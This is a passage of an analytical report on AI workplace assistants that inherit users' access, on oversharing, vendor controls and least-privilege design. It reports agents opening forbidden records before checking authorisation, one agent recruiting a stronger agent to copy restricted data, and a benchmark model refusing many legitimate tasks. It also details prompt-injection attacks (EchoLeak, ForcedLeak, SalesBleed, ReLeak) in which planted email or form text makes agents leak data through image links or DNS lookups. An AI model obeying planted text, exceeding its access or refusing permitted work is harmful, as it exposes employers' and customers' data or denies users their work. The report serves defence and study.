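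Critics reply that the difficulty of finding files was part of the protection. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job is ending. John also interviewed Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, who says that permission systems relied on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Software agents don't get tired or frustrated. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, so Bargury has a commercial reason to worry people. But Redmond also writes that security in these tenants came from obscurity before Copilot, and even Petri, who blames the permissions, calls obscurity a safety net that Copilot removes.

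The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what a permission means. Microsoft's product gives the critics some support. Copilot doesn't find a file shared by a company-wide link until the user opens the link, and Microsoft offers a control that hides files from Copilot without changing their permissions. Neither feature would make much sense if permission to open a file also meant that people should be able to find it. Minasyan also concedes that gaps in a customer's controls "become amplified".

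The critics' point about consent is less convincing when the permission was simply a mistake. Nobody at the firm ever meant Tom to read Annex C, with or without the assistant, so the right response is to fix the permission. The point is stronger when someone left material open for a reason. In 2021 the manager might have judged that an open site was convenient and that hardly anyone would look inside an old project folder. That could have been reasonable then, but the assistant made it more likely that someone would see the folder's contents, and switching it on by default gives nobody at the firm a reason to reconsider. The vendors are right that the old permission still applies, but it is poor evidence that anyone at the firm accepted the new risk.

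### How much data is overshared?

The published figures on oversharing are weak, and most come from companies that sell a solution. Concentric AI, a data-security vendor, found in 2025 research that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 tenant was overshared. Petri reports the figure without a sample size or method. Any such figure also depends on how the vendor defines oversharing, since software can count who has access to a file but somebody has to decide who should.

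The other figures come from surveys and reflect what managers say about their organisations. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. In *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, Schafer (2026) reports that 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, and 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions first. Schafer works for a consultancy with an interest in the subject.

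The base for the 43% figure is unclear. Schafer's wording suggests all 327 respondents, or about 141 people. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, applies the figure to organisations that had deployed AI, which would be about 107. Either way, many organisations turned on an assistant before checking what it could reach.

Two more vendor surveys are harder to use. *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) reports ShareGate's estimate of 77%, but "governance issues" could cover a lot besides oversharing. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports CoreView's finding that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. This finding measures worry, and it is compatible with Syskit's high adoption rate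 because a firm can delay a project and then go ahead.

There is independent evidence that the problem exists. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, wrote that some organisations had found Copilot returning sensitive information whose sharing they had never properly limited, but it gave no count. Bargury describes "many cases" in which agents revealed material to the wrong employees, also without a number. None of these sources measures how often employees receive something they shouldn't, which is what a firm deciding whether to turn on Copilot would most like to know.

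A customer can get a better figure by measuring the error rate in its own data. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) describes a Microsoft report that covers up to about a million sites and shows how many people can open each one. With some staff time, the customer could list every site that more than 100 people can open and check a random sample of the files for salaries or client records.

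### What Microsoft offers to fix it

Some of Microsoft's remedies reduce N by taking permissions away, while others reduce s by making files harder to find.

| Remedy | What it does | On by default? | Who does the work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a site's files from Copilot and company-wide search | No | Administrator, site by site | None with at least one Copilot licence |
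| Restricted access control | Limits a site to a chosen group, whatever the older permissions | No | Administrator | None with at least one Copilot licence |
| Site access review | Asks a site's owner to check who has access | No | Administrator starts it, owner does the checking | None with at least one Copilot licence |
| Sensitivity labels with encryption | Control who can open a file or copy its text | No | Administrator defines them, staff or automatic rules apply them | Depends on the Microsoft 365 plan |
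| Data loss prevention policy | Stops Copilot from summarising files with chosen labels | No | Administrator | Included in the E5 plan |
| Weekly risk assessment | Reports oversharing on the 100 most active sites | Yes | Software reports, administrator fixes | Depends on the Microsoft 365 plan |

The first three remedies belong to SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of tools that Microsoft (2026) offers to any organisation with at least one Copilot licence. Only one remedy in the table starts automatically, and it produces a report. It concentrates on the busiest sites, which makes sense for finding common problems, but it would probably miss Annex C, which was on a site nobody had visited for years. Customers can run further assessments on sites they choose, but they need to know which sites to check.

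Restricted Content Discovery is the quickest way to contain a known problem. Until this summer, Copilot could still show people files they had recently used from a restricted site. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this gap and remove the Copilot button from restricted sites. It planned to finish that month but later moved the date to late September (Microsoft, 2026).

The control still has limits. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says the control doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and that a change can take more than a week on sites with over 500,000 items. Anyone with permission can still open the files directly. Microsoft also warns against overusing the control because Copilot gives worse answers when it has less to search. An administrator can remove a site from search results altogether through an ordinary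 site setting, but then the people who work on the site can't search for its files either.

Access reviews fix the permissions themselves, but they depend on site owners who know what is in their folders and have time to look, and Annex C's owner has left. Microsoft has a separate tool for finding sites without owners, and on 17 November 2026 it announced the general release of oversharing features in an AI agent for SharePoint administrators. Administrators can ask the agent for a prioritised list of overshared sites, but somebody still has to decide which of the 400 people should keep their access.

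Labels have a similar problem, since the files nobody remembers are the least likely to have one. Automatic labelling can help if the software recognises the sensitive content. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft also plans to introduce a control in January 2027 for Cowork, one of its AI agents. The control would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if the customer's systems have already classified them as sensitive.

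Microsoft is withdrawing the remedy that came closest to a fail-safe default. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an "allowed list" of sites that administrators have checked. Once a customer turns the setting on, company-wide search and Copilot cover only those sites, plus files that users own or have already opened. The new control, Restricted Content Discovery, leaves every site discoverable until an administrator hides it, so a forgotten site that the old control would have kept hidden stays visible.

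Microsoft meant the old control to be temporary, and its limit of 100 sites made it unsuitable for large organisations (Berry, 2026, *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*). But it came with ordinary SharePoint plans, whereas customers without a qualifying Copilot licence must buy a separate plan for every SharePoint user to get its replacement.

Microsoft has blocked new use of Restricted SharePoint Search since 31 July 2026 and will retire it by 31 January 2027. Its *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) tells customers that their settings will not be transferred and that restricted content "may become discoverable" if they do nothing. A firm that approved 60 sites in 2024 and hid the rest therefore has until the end of January to work out which of the hidden sites it still needs to hide.

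## What have security incidents shown about inherited access?

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider can exploit an assistant's inherited access against its users. None of the cases below includes a confirmed data theft, but they show what failed and who could have prevented it. In some cases only the vendor could have, while in others the customer could have changed a setting if anyone there had known about it.

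The cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's Now Assist. Agentforce is a platform for building AI agents that work on a company's customer records. Now Assist adds AI agents to the ServiceNow software that large organisations use to handle requests to their IT and personnel departments.

| Case | What the feature could reach | Who set the default | What failed | Known harm | Who fixed it | Who bore the cost |
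|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-email fault, Copilot, early 2026 | The user's sent and draft emails | The customer had set a block | Microsoft's code ignored the block | No outsider got in; number of customers unknown | Microsoft | Microsoft for the fix, customers for checking their exposure |
| "BodySnatcher", ServiceNow, October 2025 | Anything an impersonated user could do | ServiceNow | Identity checks, plus an overly powerful example agent | None known | ServiceNow | ServiceNow, and customers who run their own copy and had to update it |
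| Agent discovery, ServiceNow, 2025 | Records open to whoever starts the agent | ServiceNow | Nothing, in ServiceNow's view | None known | Nobody; ServiceNow clarified its documentation | Customers, who have to change the settings |
| EchoLeak, Copilot, 2025 | The user's emails and files | Microsoft | Filters for planted instructions and outgoing data | None known | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce, 2025 | Customer records | The customer turned on a web form; Salesforce decided which addresses to trust | The agent obeyed text from the form | None known | Salesforce | Salesforce for the fix, customers for auditing old records |

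The last column counts work and not money, because the published accounts give no financial losses.

### Mistakes in the vendor's code

The customers in the confidential-email case had labelled sensitive emails "Confidential" and set up a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from using them. On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using some of these emails anyway, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by 24 February.

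According to Office365ITPros, the fault should have been easy to test for because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. It also affected the site's own tenant, but the author learned of it only from a reader's comment, after Microsoft had fixed it.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this technically true but beside the point, because the customers had barred the assistant, not the user. That seems right, since the customers had made a decision about the assistant and the software didn't follow it. In ordinary oversharing, the customer has made no such decision, so the vendor and the customer can argue about what an old permission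 means.

The fault could cause modest harm. Suppose Tom asks Copilot to summarise his week, and the summary includes a confidential draft about a client's merger. He may paste it into a message to colleagues without noticing. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* reports that Microsoft has not said how many customers were affected. It advised administrators to look up the advisory and regulated firms to record when they learned of the fault. This work fell to the customers who had done the most to prevent the problem.

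BodySnatcher, a flaw in ServiceNow, was far more dangerous. ServiceNow lets outside chat programs send requests to its software, and it had added new connections of this kind for its AI agents. AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, found that these connections used the same secret credential at every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. An outsider with the credential could therefore pose as an administrator without a password or a second sign-in step.

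Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, judged that these mistakes alone carried fairly little risk, partly because the intruder could send messages but not see the replies. They became serious when combined with an example AI agent that ServiceNow had shipped to every customer. The agent could create records in any table, and Costello showed that an outsider could use it to create a new administrator account. The outsider didn't have to trick the model, because the system treated their instructions as an administrator's.

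ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The vendor therefore classified it as a failure of least privilege. Once the coding errors had let an intruder in, the default agent's powers determined how much damage the intruder could do. Fixing only the sign-in check would have left every customer with an agent that had those powers, which an intruder could use if another flaw gave them access.

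AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and removed the agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers did not need to act if ServiceNow hosted their software, but those running their own copies had to install the update.

### Defaults that work as designed

ServiceNow's other case involves default settings rather than a coding error. A feature called agent discovery lets Now Assist agents find other agents and pass them work they can't do themselves. AppOmni found that three defaults made this possible: the standard language model supported discovery, ServiceNow put agents in the same chat channel into one team, and it made each published agent discoverable. By default, agents also run with the privileges of the user who starts them.

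Costello tested this with a low-level account that could create support tickets but could not read anyone else's. Costello planted instructions in one of the account's tickets and then, as an administrator, asked an agent to process it. Although ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one that the low-level account could read.

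This is another case of the confused deputy, and delegated access doesn't prevent it, just as it didn't protect Tom from the stranger's email. A low-level user wrote the ticket, but the agent had the access of the administrator who started it. The danger is therefore greater when the person using the agent is more senior.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The behaviour has some merit, because customers buy agents to get work done and discovery saves them from designing every handover in advance. A related setting can force all of an agent's tools to act without a person's approval, but ServiceNow had chosen the safer default of leaving it off unless a customer turns it on.

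The parties describe the cause differently, and the wording affects who looks responsible. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the attack was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Yet AppOmni also calls the problem one of "misconfigurations", which suggests that a customer made a mistake. A customer who never opened the settings page would have had all three of the risky defaults. These are better called unsafe defaults, with "misconfiguration" kept for settings the customer chose, such as turning off human approval for every tool.

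The customer still has to carry out the recommended remedies. AppOmni advises administrators to require approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams. These steps are sensible, but administrators need to know that discovery exists, and according to the report, most don't realise that the components behind it exist.

None of the five cases is purely a customer's misconfiguration. The salary file that a manager left open to the whole firm would qualify, but such cases rarely become public because customers have good reason to keep quiet and researchers get little credit for finding one company's folder with the wrong permissions. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how common customer mistakes are.

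### Text from strangers

Planted instructions were a known problem well before EchoLeak. Zenity recounts that in June 2023 the researcher Johann Rehberger made Microsoft's Bing assistant leak data by having it display an image. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that instructions posted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant expose data from private channels. The same month, Zenity's Michael Bargury demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at a security conference.

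The security firm Aim Labs published the EchoLeak attack on 11 June 2025. It needed less from the victim than most earlier attacks because it was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open a message or follow a link. *EchoLeak* (2025), a scholarly case study, describes how an outsider with no account at the victim's organisation sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with private material and follow those instructions.

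The private text got out through an image in Copilot's answer, whose web address included the text. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the browser sent the address, and the text in it, to the outsider's server. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for spotting planted instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and its browser rules about which sites could supply content. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would not have stopped the attack, because displaying an image was enough.

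In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls the combination behind such attacks a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Inherited access gives an AI feature private data from the first day, and anyone who knows a user's address can send malicious text to an email assistant. Blocking the way to send data out is the easiest fix for a vendor that doesn't make the product useless, and both Microsoft and Salesforce have concentrated on it.

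Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores treat the attack as easy and the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also counted some ability to alter data, but the larger difference is in "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources that a different component protects. Only Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this, which by itself added 1.1 points to its score.

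Microsoft's answer fits the case better. The flaw was in Copilot, but the data at risk was in mailboxes and file stores whose permission checks worked correctly. Because Copilot inherited the user's access, the flaw put everything the user could open at risk. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that customers were exposed under the settings Microsoft shipped, and that Microsoft said no attacker had reached customer data.

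ForcedLeak worked in a similar way through a sales form. Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, which turns an enquiry on their website into a record for the sales team. The security firm Noma showed that a stranger could put instructions in the form and an Agentforce agent would follow them when it later read the record. According to SC Media, the data within reach included email addresses, sales pipeline information and historical records.

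Customers had to turn the form on, but calling that a misconfiguration would be harsh, because the form is meant to collect text from strangers. Salesforce was responsible for the route by which data could leave. It had let a web domain's registration expire, so an attacker could have taken the domain over, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce secured the domain again and, on 8 September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents.

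That stopped the known leak, but instructions planted earlier could still be in customers' records. Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with Salesforce, passed on Noma's advice to audit all existing sales leads for suspicious entries. This would be a considerable job for a company with 200,000 old leads, and the customer has to do it even though the weakness was in the vendor's product.

Both fixes stopped only the attacks they were designed for. In June 2026, Zenity told Salesforce that instructions in the same web form could again make an Agentforce agent leak customer records (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). This attack, "SalesBleed", got around the trusted-address control by hiding data in the lookups computers make to locate a website. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. In its test, Zenity asked for company names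 and deal sizes, but it could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026 for the security company Cato Networks, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each begins with an email that the target never has to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. That code was able to contact the outside world, although Microsoft had documented that it could not. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

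Two other Copilot flaws became public in the summer of 2026. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link and could expose emails, files and one-time sign-in codes, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Those codes can open accounts outside Microsoft 365, so an assistant that reads the inbox may expose accounts beyond the vendor's own suite. In August the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which also began with a malicious link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

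*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team at Cato found both flaws and concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, and more findings could simply mean that more people are looking. But the repeated findings do suggest that vendors are blocking ways to send data out one at a time. The agent still reads strangers' text with full access to private data, so the next researcher only has to find another way to get the data out.

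The repair times also suggest that flaws in a model's behavior are harder to fix than ordinary security mistakes. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher in 7 days, whereas Salesforce took 42 days to enforce trusted addresses after Noma's report. Microsoft needed at least three months to fix EchoLeak, which it learned of in January 2025 and finished patching in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Three cases can't prove much, but a model's readiness to follow instructions in the text it reads isn't a specific mistake that an engineer can correct, as a shared password is.

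### Who could have prevented each failure

A simple way to sort the cases is to ask what change would have prevented the failure and who was able to make it.

| Cause | Clearest example | What would have prevented it | Who could have done that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor coding error | Confidential-email fault | Testing the block in every mail folder | The vendor |
| Unsafe default | Agent discovery | Keeping agents apart until an administrator connects them | The vendor before release; the customer afterwards, if it knows |
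| Customer misconfiguration | A salary file open to all staff | Correcting the file's permissions | The customer |
| Untrusted content | EchoLeak | Separating outside text from private data, or closing every exit | Mostly the vendor; the customer can limit what the assistant reads |

Remedies for one cause often don't address another. An access review is the right response to the salary file, but it would not have prevented EchoLeak, because employees are supposed to be able to read their own email. It would only have reduced the number of files an attacker could steal. Better testing would have caught the confidential-email fault, but it would not have found a fault in ServiceNow's agent discovery, because that feature was working as planned.

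Some cases have more than one cause. BodySnatcher combined coding errors with an unsafe default. ForcedLeak combined text from a stranger, a domain that Salesforce had let expire, and a form that the customer had chosen to use. The customer's choice was reasonable given what it knew, and only Salesforce could have known that the domain had expired. Customers are easy to blame in such cases because they are often the last to act, by switching something on.

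Responsibility is hardest to assign when an incident starts with untrusted content. The attacker is to blame, but is usually anonymous and abroad. The vendor can fairly say that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, and the customer can reply that the vendor knew this when it connected the assistant to the inbox. If the vendor had left the feature off until someone at the customer had considered that risk, someone there would have accepted it, though the feature would have been no safer.

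### Why confirmed losses are so hard to find

The closest thing to a confirmed intrusion at any of these vendors may not have involved AI. In June 2026, ServiceNow disclosed that people had used a flaw to query customers' tables without signing in. RH-ISAC's *ServiceNow Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Enabled Unauthorized Customer Data Access* describes the successful queries as confirmed. But ServiceNow thought the activity might have come from security researchers or customers doing their own research, according to The National CIO Review's *ServiceNow Responds to Security Issue After Unauthenticated Access Reports*. No published account connects the queries to an AI feature.

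The episode shows that a cloud vendor can fix a flaw with little public record. The Hacker News (2026) reported that only customers could read ServiceNow's advisory, that the flaw had no CVE number (the standard public identifier for a vulnerability), and that the first details appeared on Reddit. ServiceNow installed the update itself. Customers then had to work out which tables and fields strangers had queried and whether these contained passwords or other credentials, according to TechInformed. An AI assistant would make this work harder, since an attacker's queries may look like an employee's ordinary questions.

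When a flaw has a public record, the record can seem more reassuring than it should. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of EchoLeak as "none", but according to GCVE, it recorded this on 14 June 2025, three days after Microsoft published the flaw. For BodySnatcher, the gap was two days. The EchoLeak entry also includes an automated forecast from November 2026 of a 7% chance of exploitation, although Microsoft had repaired the only copy of the service 18 months earlier. These tracking systems were designed for software that customers install and update, and they are poorly suited to a cloud assistant.

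Incident databases can also err in the other direction, by recording the discovery of a flaw as harm. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes flaws that Capsule Security found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. The entry classifies them as having caused direct harm because they were exploited "in practice", but its AI-generated summary mentions only the researchers' discovery and the vendors' patches. The MIT AI Agent Index, by contrast, labels AppOmni's work on agent discovery "risk research, not an incident report". Anyone counting incidents from such databases needs to check whether each entry records an actual incident or only research.

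Nearly all of those who found these flaws also sell protection against them. SecurityBrief UK reported that AppOmni introduced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents alongside its research, and AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. There is little reason to doubt that the flaws exist, because Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow fixed them and ServiceNow credited Costello by name. The commercial interest gives more reason to doubt claims about how likely an attack is, because a demonstration can't establish that.

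The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence. Suppose attackers had stolen data through assistants at 50 organisations, one victim in ten had noticed, and one in five of those had said so publicly. Each theft would then have a 2% chance of becoming known, and the chance that none became known would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how several dozen thefts could easily go unconfirmed.

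## What would narrower default permissions look like?

After the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, the vendors mostly closed the routes by which data could leave. Narrower default permissions take effect earlier, by limiting what an assistant can read or do. Vendors have roughly five options, which they can combine.

| Default | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed | What it costs the user |
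|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can open | Reading files the user may not open | All of the user's mail and files, including overshared ones | Nothing |
| Selected sources | Answers from forgotten sites and unrelated mailboxes | Everything in the chosen sources | Someone has to choose them, and the assistant misses the rest |
| Read-only access | Edits, deletions and messages by the assistant | Everything it can read, which may still leak through an image or link | The user makes changes by hand |
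| One task, for a limited time | Use of unrelated files, or of access left over from an earlier job | The files the task needs | Refusals when the system misjudges the task |
| Approval before consequential actions | Actions the user notices and refuses | Whatever the assistant reads without asking, and actions the user approves by mistake | Interruptions |

Microsoft has argued for a version of the second option, but for its competitors' assistants. Its *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* recommends that they return the least data by default, require an explicit user action for more, and let customers choose which sites the assistants can reach. Microsoft says it is worried about data leaving its cloud, and it has an obvious interest in the matter. But a customer could reasonably ask for the same limits on Copilot.

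The same paper shows how a source limit can fail. In Microsoft's May 2026 tests, a user had lost access to a site now restricted to a chosen group. Claude could not open a file on the site, but it still gave the user a rough summary of the file from search metadata. A limit on sources therefore has to cover the search index as well as the files.

### One invoice request, step by step

Suppose Tom, the accountant, asks for a summary of the invoices that a supplier called Hartley sent in November. There are 12 of them, and Tom can open 20,000 files. A task-limited design could work like this:

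1. The app records Tom's request before the assistant opens any document, so planted text can't change what the task is.
2. A separate service turns the request into a permission to read Hartley's November invoices and return an answer to Tom.
3. The service issues a credential with that permission. It names both Tom and the agent, and it expires after ten minutes.
4. The file store checks each request against Tom's own permissions and against the task.
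5. One invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to email the payroll file to a stranger. If the assistant tries, the file store refuses to open the payroll file, and the mail service refuses to send anything.
6. Tom gets his summary, the credential expires, and the log shows 12 files read and two requests refused.

The assistant can reach a file only if the app's permission covers it, Tom may open it, and the task requires it. This limits the assistant to 12 files, instead of the 20,000 it could reach under ordinary delegated access.

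The hidden text could still make the assistant report the wrong total, or leak those 12 invoices through an image as EchoLeak did. The second step is also difficult because something has to work out T before the assistant reads anything.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that narrows permissions for payments and other actions. OAuth, the usual web standard for giving an app access to an account, can grant permission to transfer money but normally doesn't specify the amount or recipient. In their system, each server works out from the user's request exactly which calls it should receive. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, and the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but asks the user about a $101 payment.

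The system let all 100 ordinary tasks through and blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's request. But Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous. They suggest that an agent could restate a vague request for the user to confirm, which would help with a request like "sort out Hartley".

Even a clear request may not have a single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one such set for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the service Copilot uses to search a tenant's data, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's equivalent. Each set allowed operations the others did not, so somebody has to decide which extra access is least harmful. Microsoft's own permission ratings are a poor guide, because they give the same level to one permission that reaches 11 operations and another that reaches 355.

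### How a read-only limit gets lost

Suppose Tom also wants the totals in a spreadsheet. His assistant has read-only access, so it passes the job to a spreadsheet agent. That agent runs under a service identity that can edit everything on the finance department's site.

One invoice contains a planted line claiming that Hartley has a new bank account and that the supplier list needs updating. The assistant includes the line in its message, and the spreadsheet agent changes the list. The firm's next payment to Hartley will go to a criminal, even though the assistant kept to its read-only limit.

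The limit failed because the assistant passed on the text without the restriction. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, in which the last agent in the chain has valid credentials but its action is no longer clearly connected to what the user authorised. Agent discovery in ServiceNow allowed something similar when one agent recruited a more powerful one.

The remedy is to give the second agent a narrower credential based on the first agent's task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority. Tom's assistant needs to read 12 invoices and the spreadsheet agent needs to create one file, but neither needs access to the supplier list. This works only if the spreadsheet agent gives up its standing access for the job, since otherwise it can use that instead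 of the narrower credential.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If an agent has its own identity, the audit log can show which files Tom opened and which his agent opened. Investigators need this after a prompt injection, because otherwise everything might appear to be Tom's doing. An administrator can also suspend the agent without locking Tom out.

But a separate identity can widen access if it has broad permissions of its own, as the company-wide developers' assistant does in Goel's example. The log would then accurately record the agent reading things that Tom was never allowed to see. For this reason, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers to pass on the user's identity with each call.

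Surapani and colleagues recommend using one credential to prove which agent is running and another to authorise each action. The first can be long-lived, while the second should be short-lived and depend on who is asking and for what. They also recommend a fresh review when an agent gains new tools. An agent approved to read calendars may later be able to send email, which the original approval didn't cover.

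A short-lived credential limits what a thief can do with it and stops an agent from using old access for a new purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a particular file for one step. An ordinary list of allowed files would leave that file open for the whole job. The paper's system withdraws access when the step ends but, like the list, doesn't protect the file during the step.

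These checks take little computing time. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (Chinthareddy, 2025) reports that validating a credential in a small prototype took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 90 to 120 milliseconds for the whole request. The larger burden is on staff, who have to decide which roles may use which tools.

The checks also need to be outside the model, because agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Agents did so more often after a temporary failure, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

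Narrower defaults would also need to limit how an agent uses each tool, not just which tools it has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they restrict which tools an agent can see but don't, by default, check whether each use is authorised. Under those defaults, an agent with an email tool could write to anyone.

### DeputyBench

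A vendor could leave access broad and rely on the model to work out what each person is entitled to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well current models do this. Its agents have more access than any one person who sends them requests, and the underlying software carries out every call they make.

Each task has two versions with the same request. Company records show that the request is authorised in one version but not in the other. For example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. A careful agent finds the policy, checks the verification and then either pays or refuses. An agent that opens the bank record first has broken the rule, even if it then refuses the payment.

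An agent passes a pair only if it does no harm in either version and completes the authorised work. An agent that always refused or always complied would therefore score zero. Zhao and Lin ran 11 model configurations on 100 such pairs, covering risks such as payment fraud, privacy violations and customers pretending to be someone else.

| Model | Pairs passed | Unauthorised version: only read something forbidden | Unauthorised version: took a forbidden action or disclosed data | Authorised version: completed the work without harm |
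|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8% | 15.3% | 7.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8% | 16.7% | 8.1% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 55.8% |
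| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7% | 24.7% | 16.7% | 44.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3% | 28.0% | 32.8% | 59.2% |

The top two models are effectively tied overall, but they fail in opposite ways. On the 42 tasks that restrict what the agent may read, GPT 6.2 Astra passed 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon passed 10.3%. On the other 58, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra 50.9%. Neon tended to open everything at once and then make the right decision, while Astra refused many legitimate tasks.

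Across all the models, 78.3% of the 1,115 violations were reads made before the agent checked whether it was allowed to look. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures made too early. The remaining 9.3% were bad decisions made after the agent had seen the relevant facts.

Zhao and Lin then wrote a separate set of tasks, which they fixed before running any model, and gave four of the models a checklist of about sixty words. It named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions were met. On the 12 tasks with restricted reading, success rates that had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across the models rose to between 97.2% and 100%. That is encouraging, but whoever writes the checklist has to know which rules apply. Over the full set of 24 tasks, only one of the four models' gains remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

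The main scores have other limits. Zhao and Lin used earlier model runs to decide which of the 100 tasks to keep, and replaced five after seeing results. The tasks are in Chinese, the companies are invented, and no document contains planted instructions. The ranking also depends heavily on how many tasks restrict reading. If premature reads didn't count, Neon would score 92.7%.

The benchmark measures a model's judgment when no other control would block its actions. A file store that checked the employee's own permissions would have blocked many of the forbidden reads, whichever model made the request. Zhao and Lin conclude much the same, and treat the model's judgment as one layer of defence on top of controls in the business systems.

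### How much work gets lost

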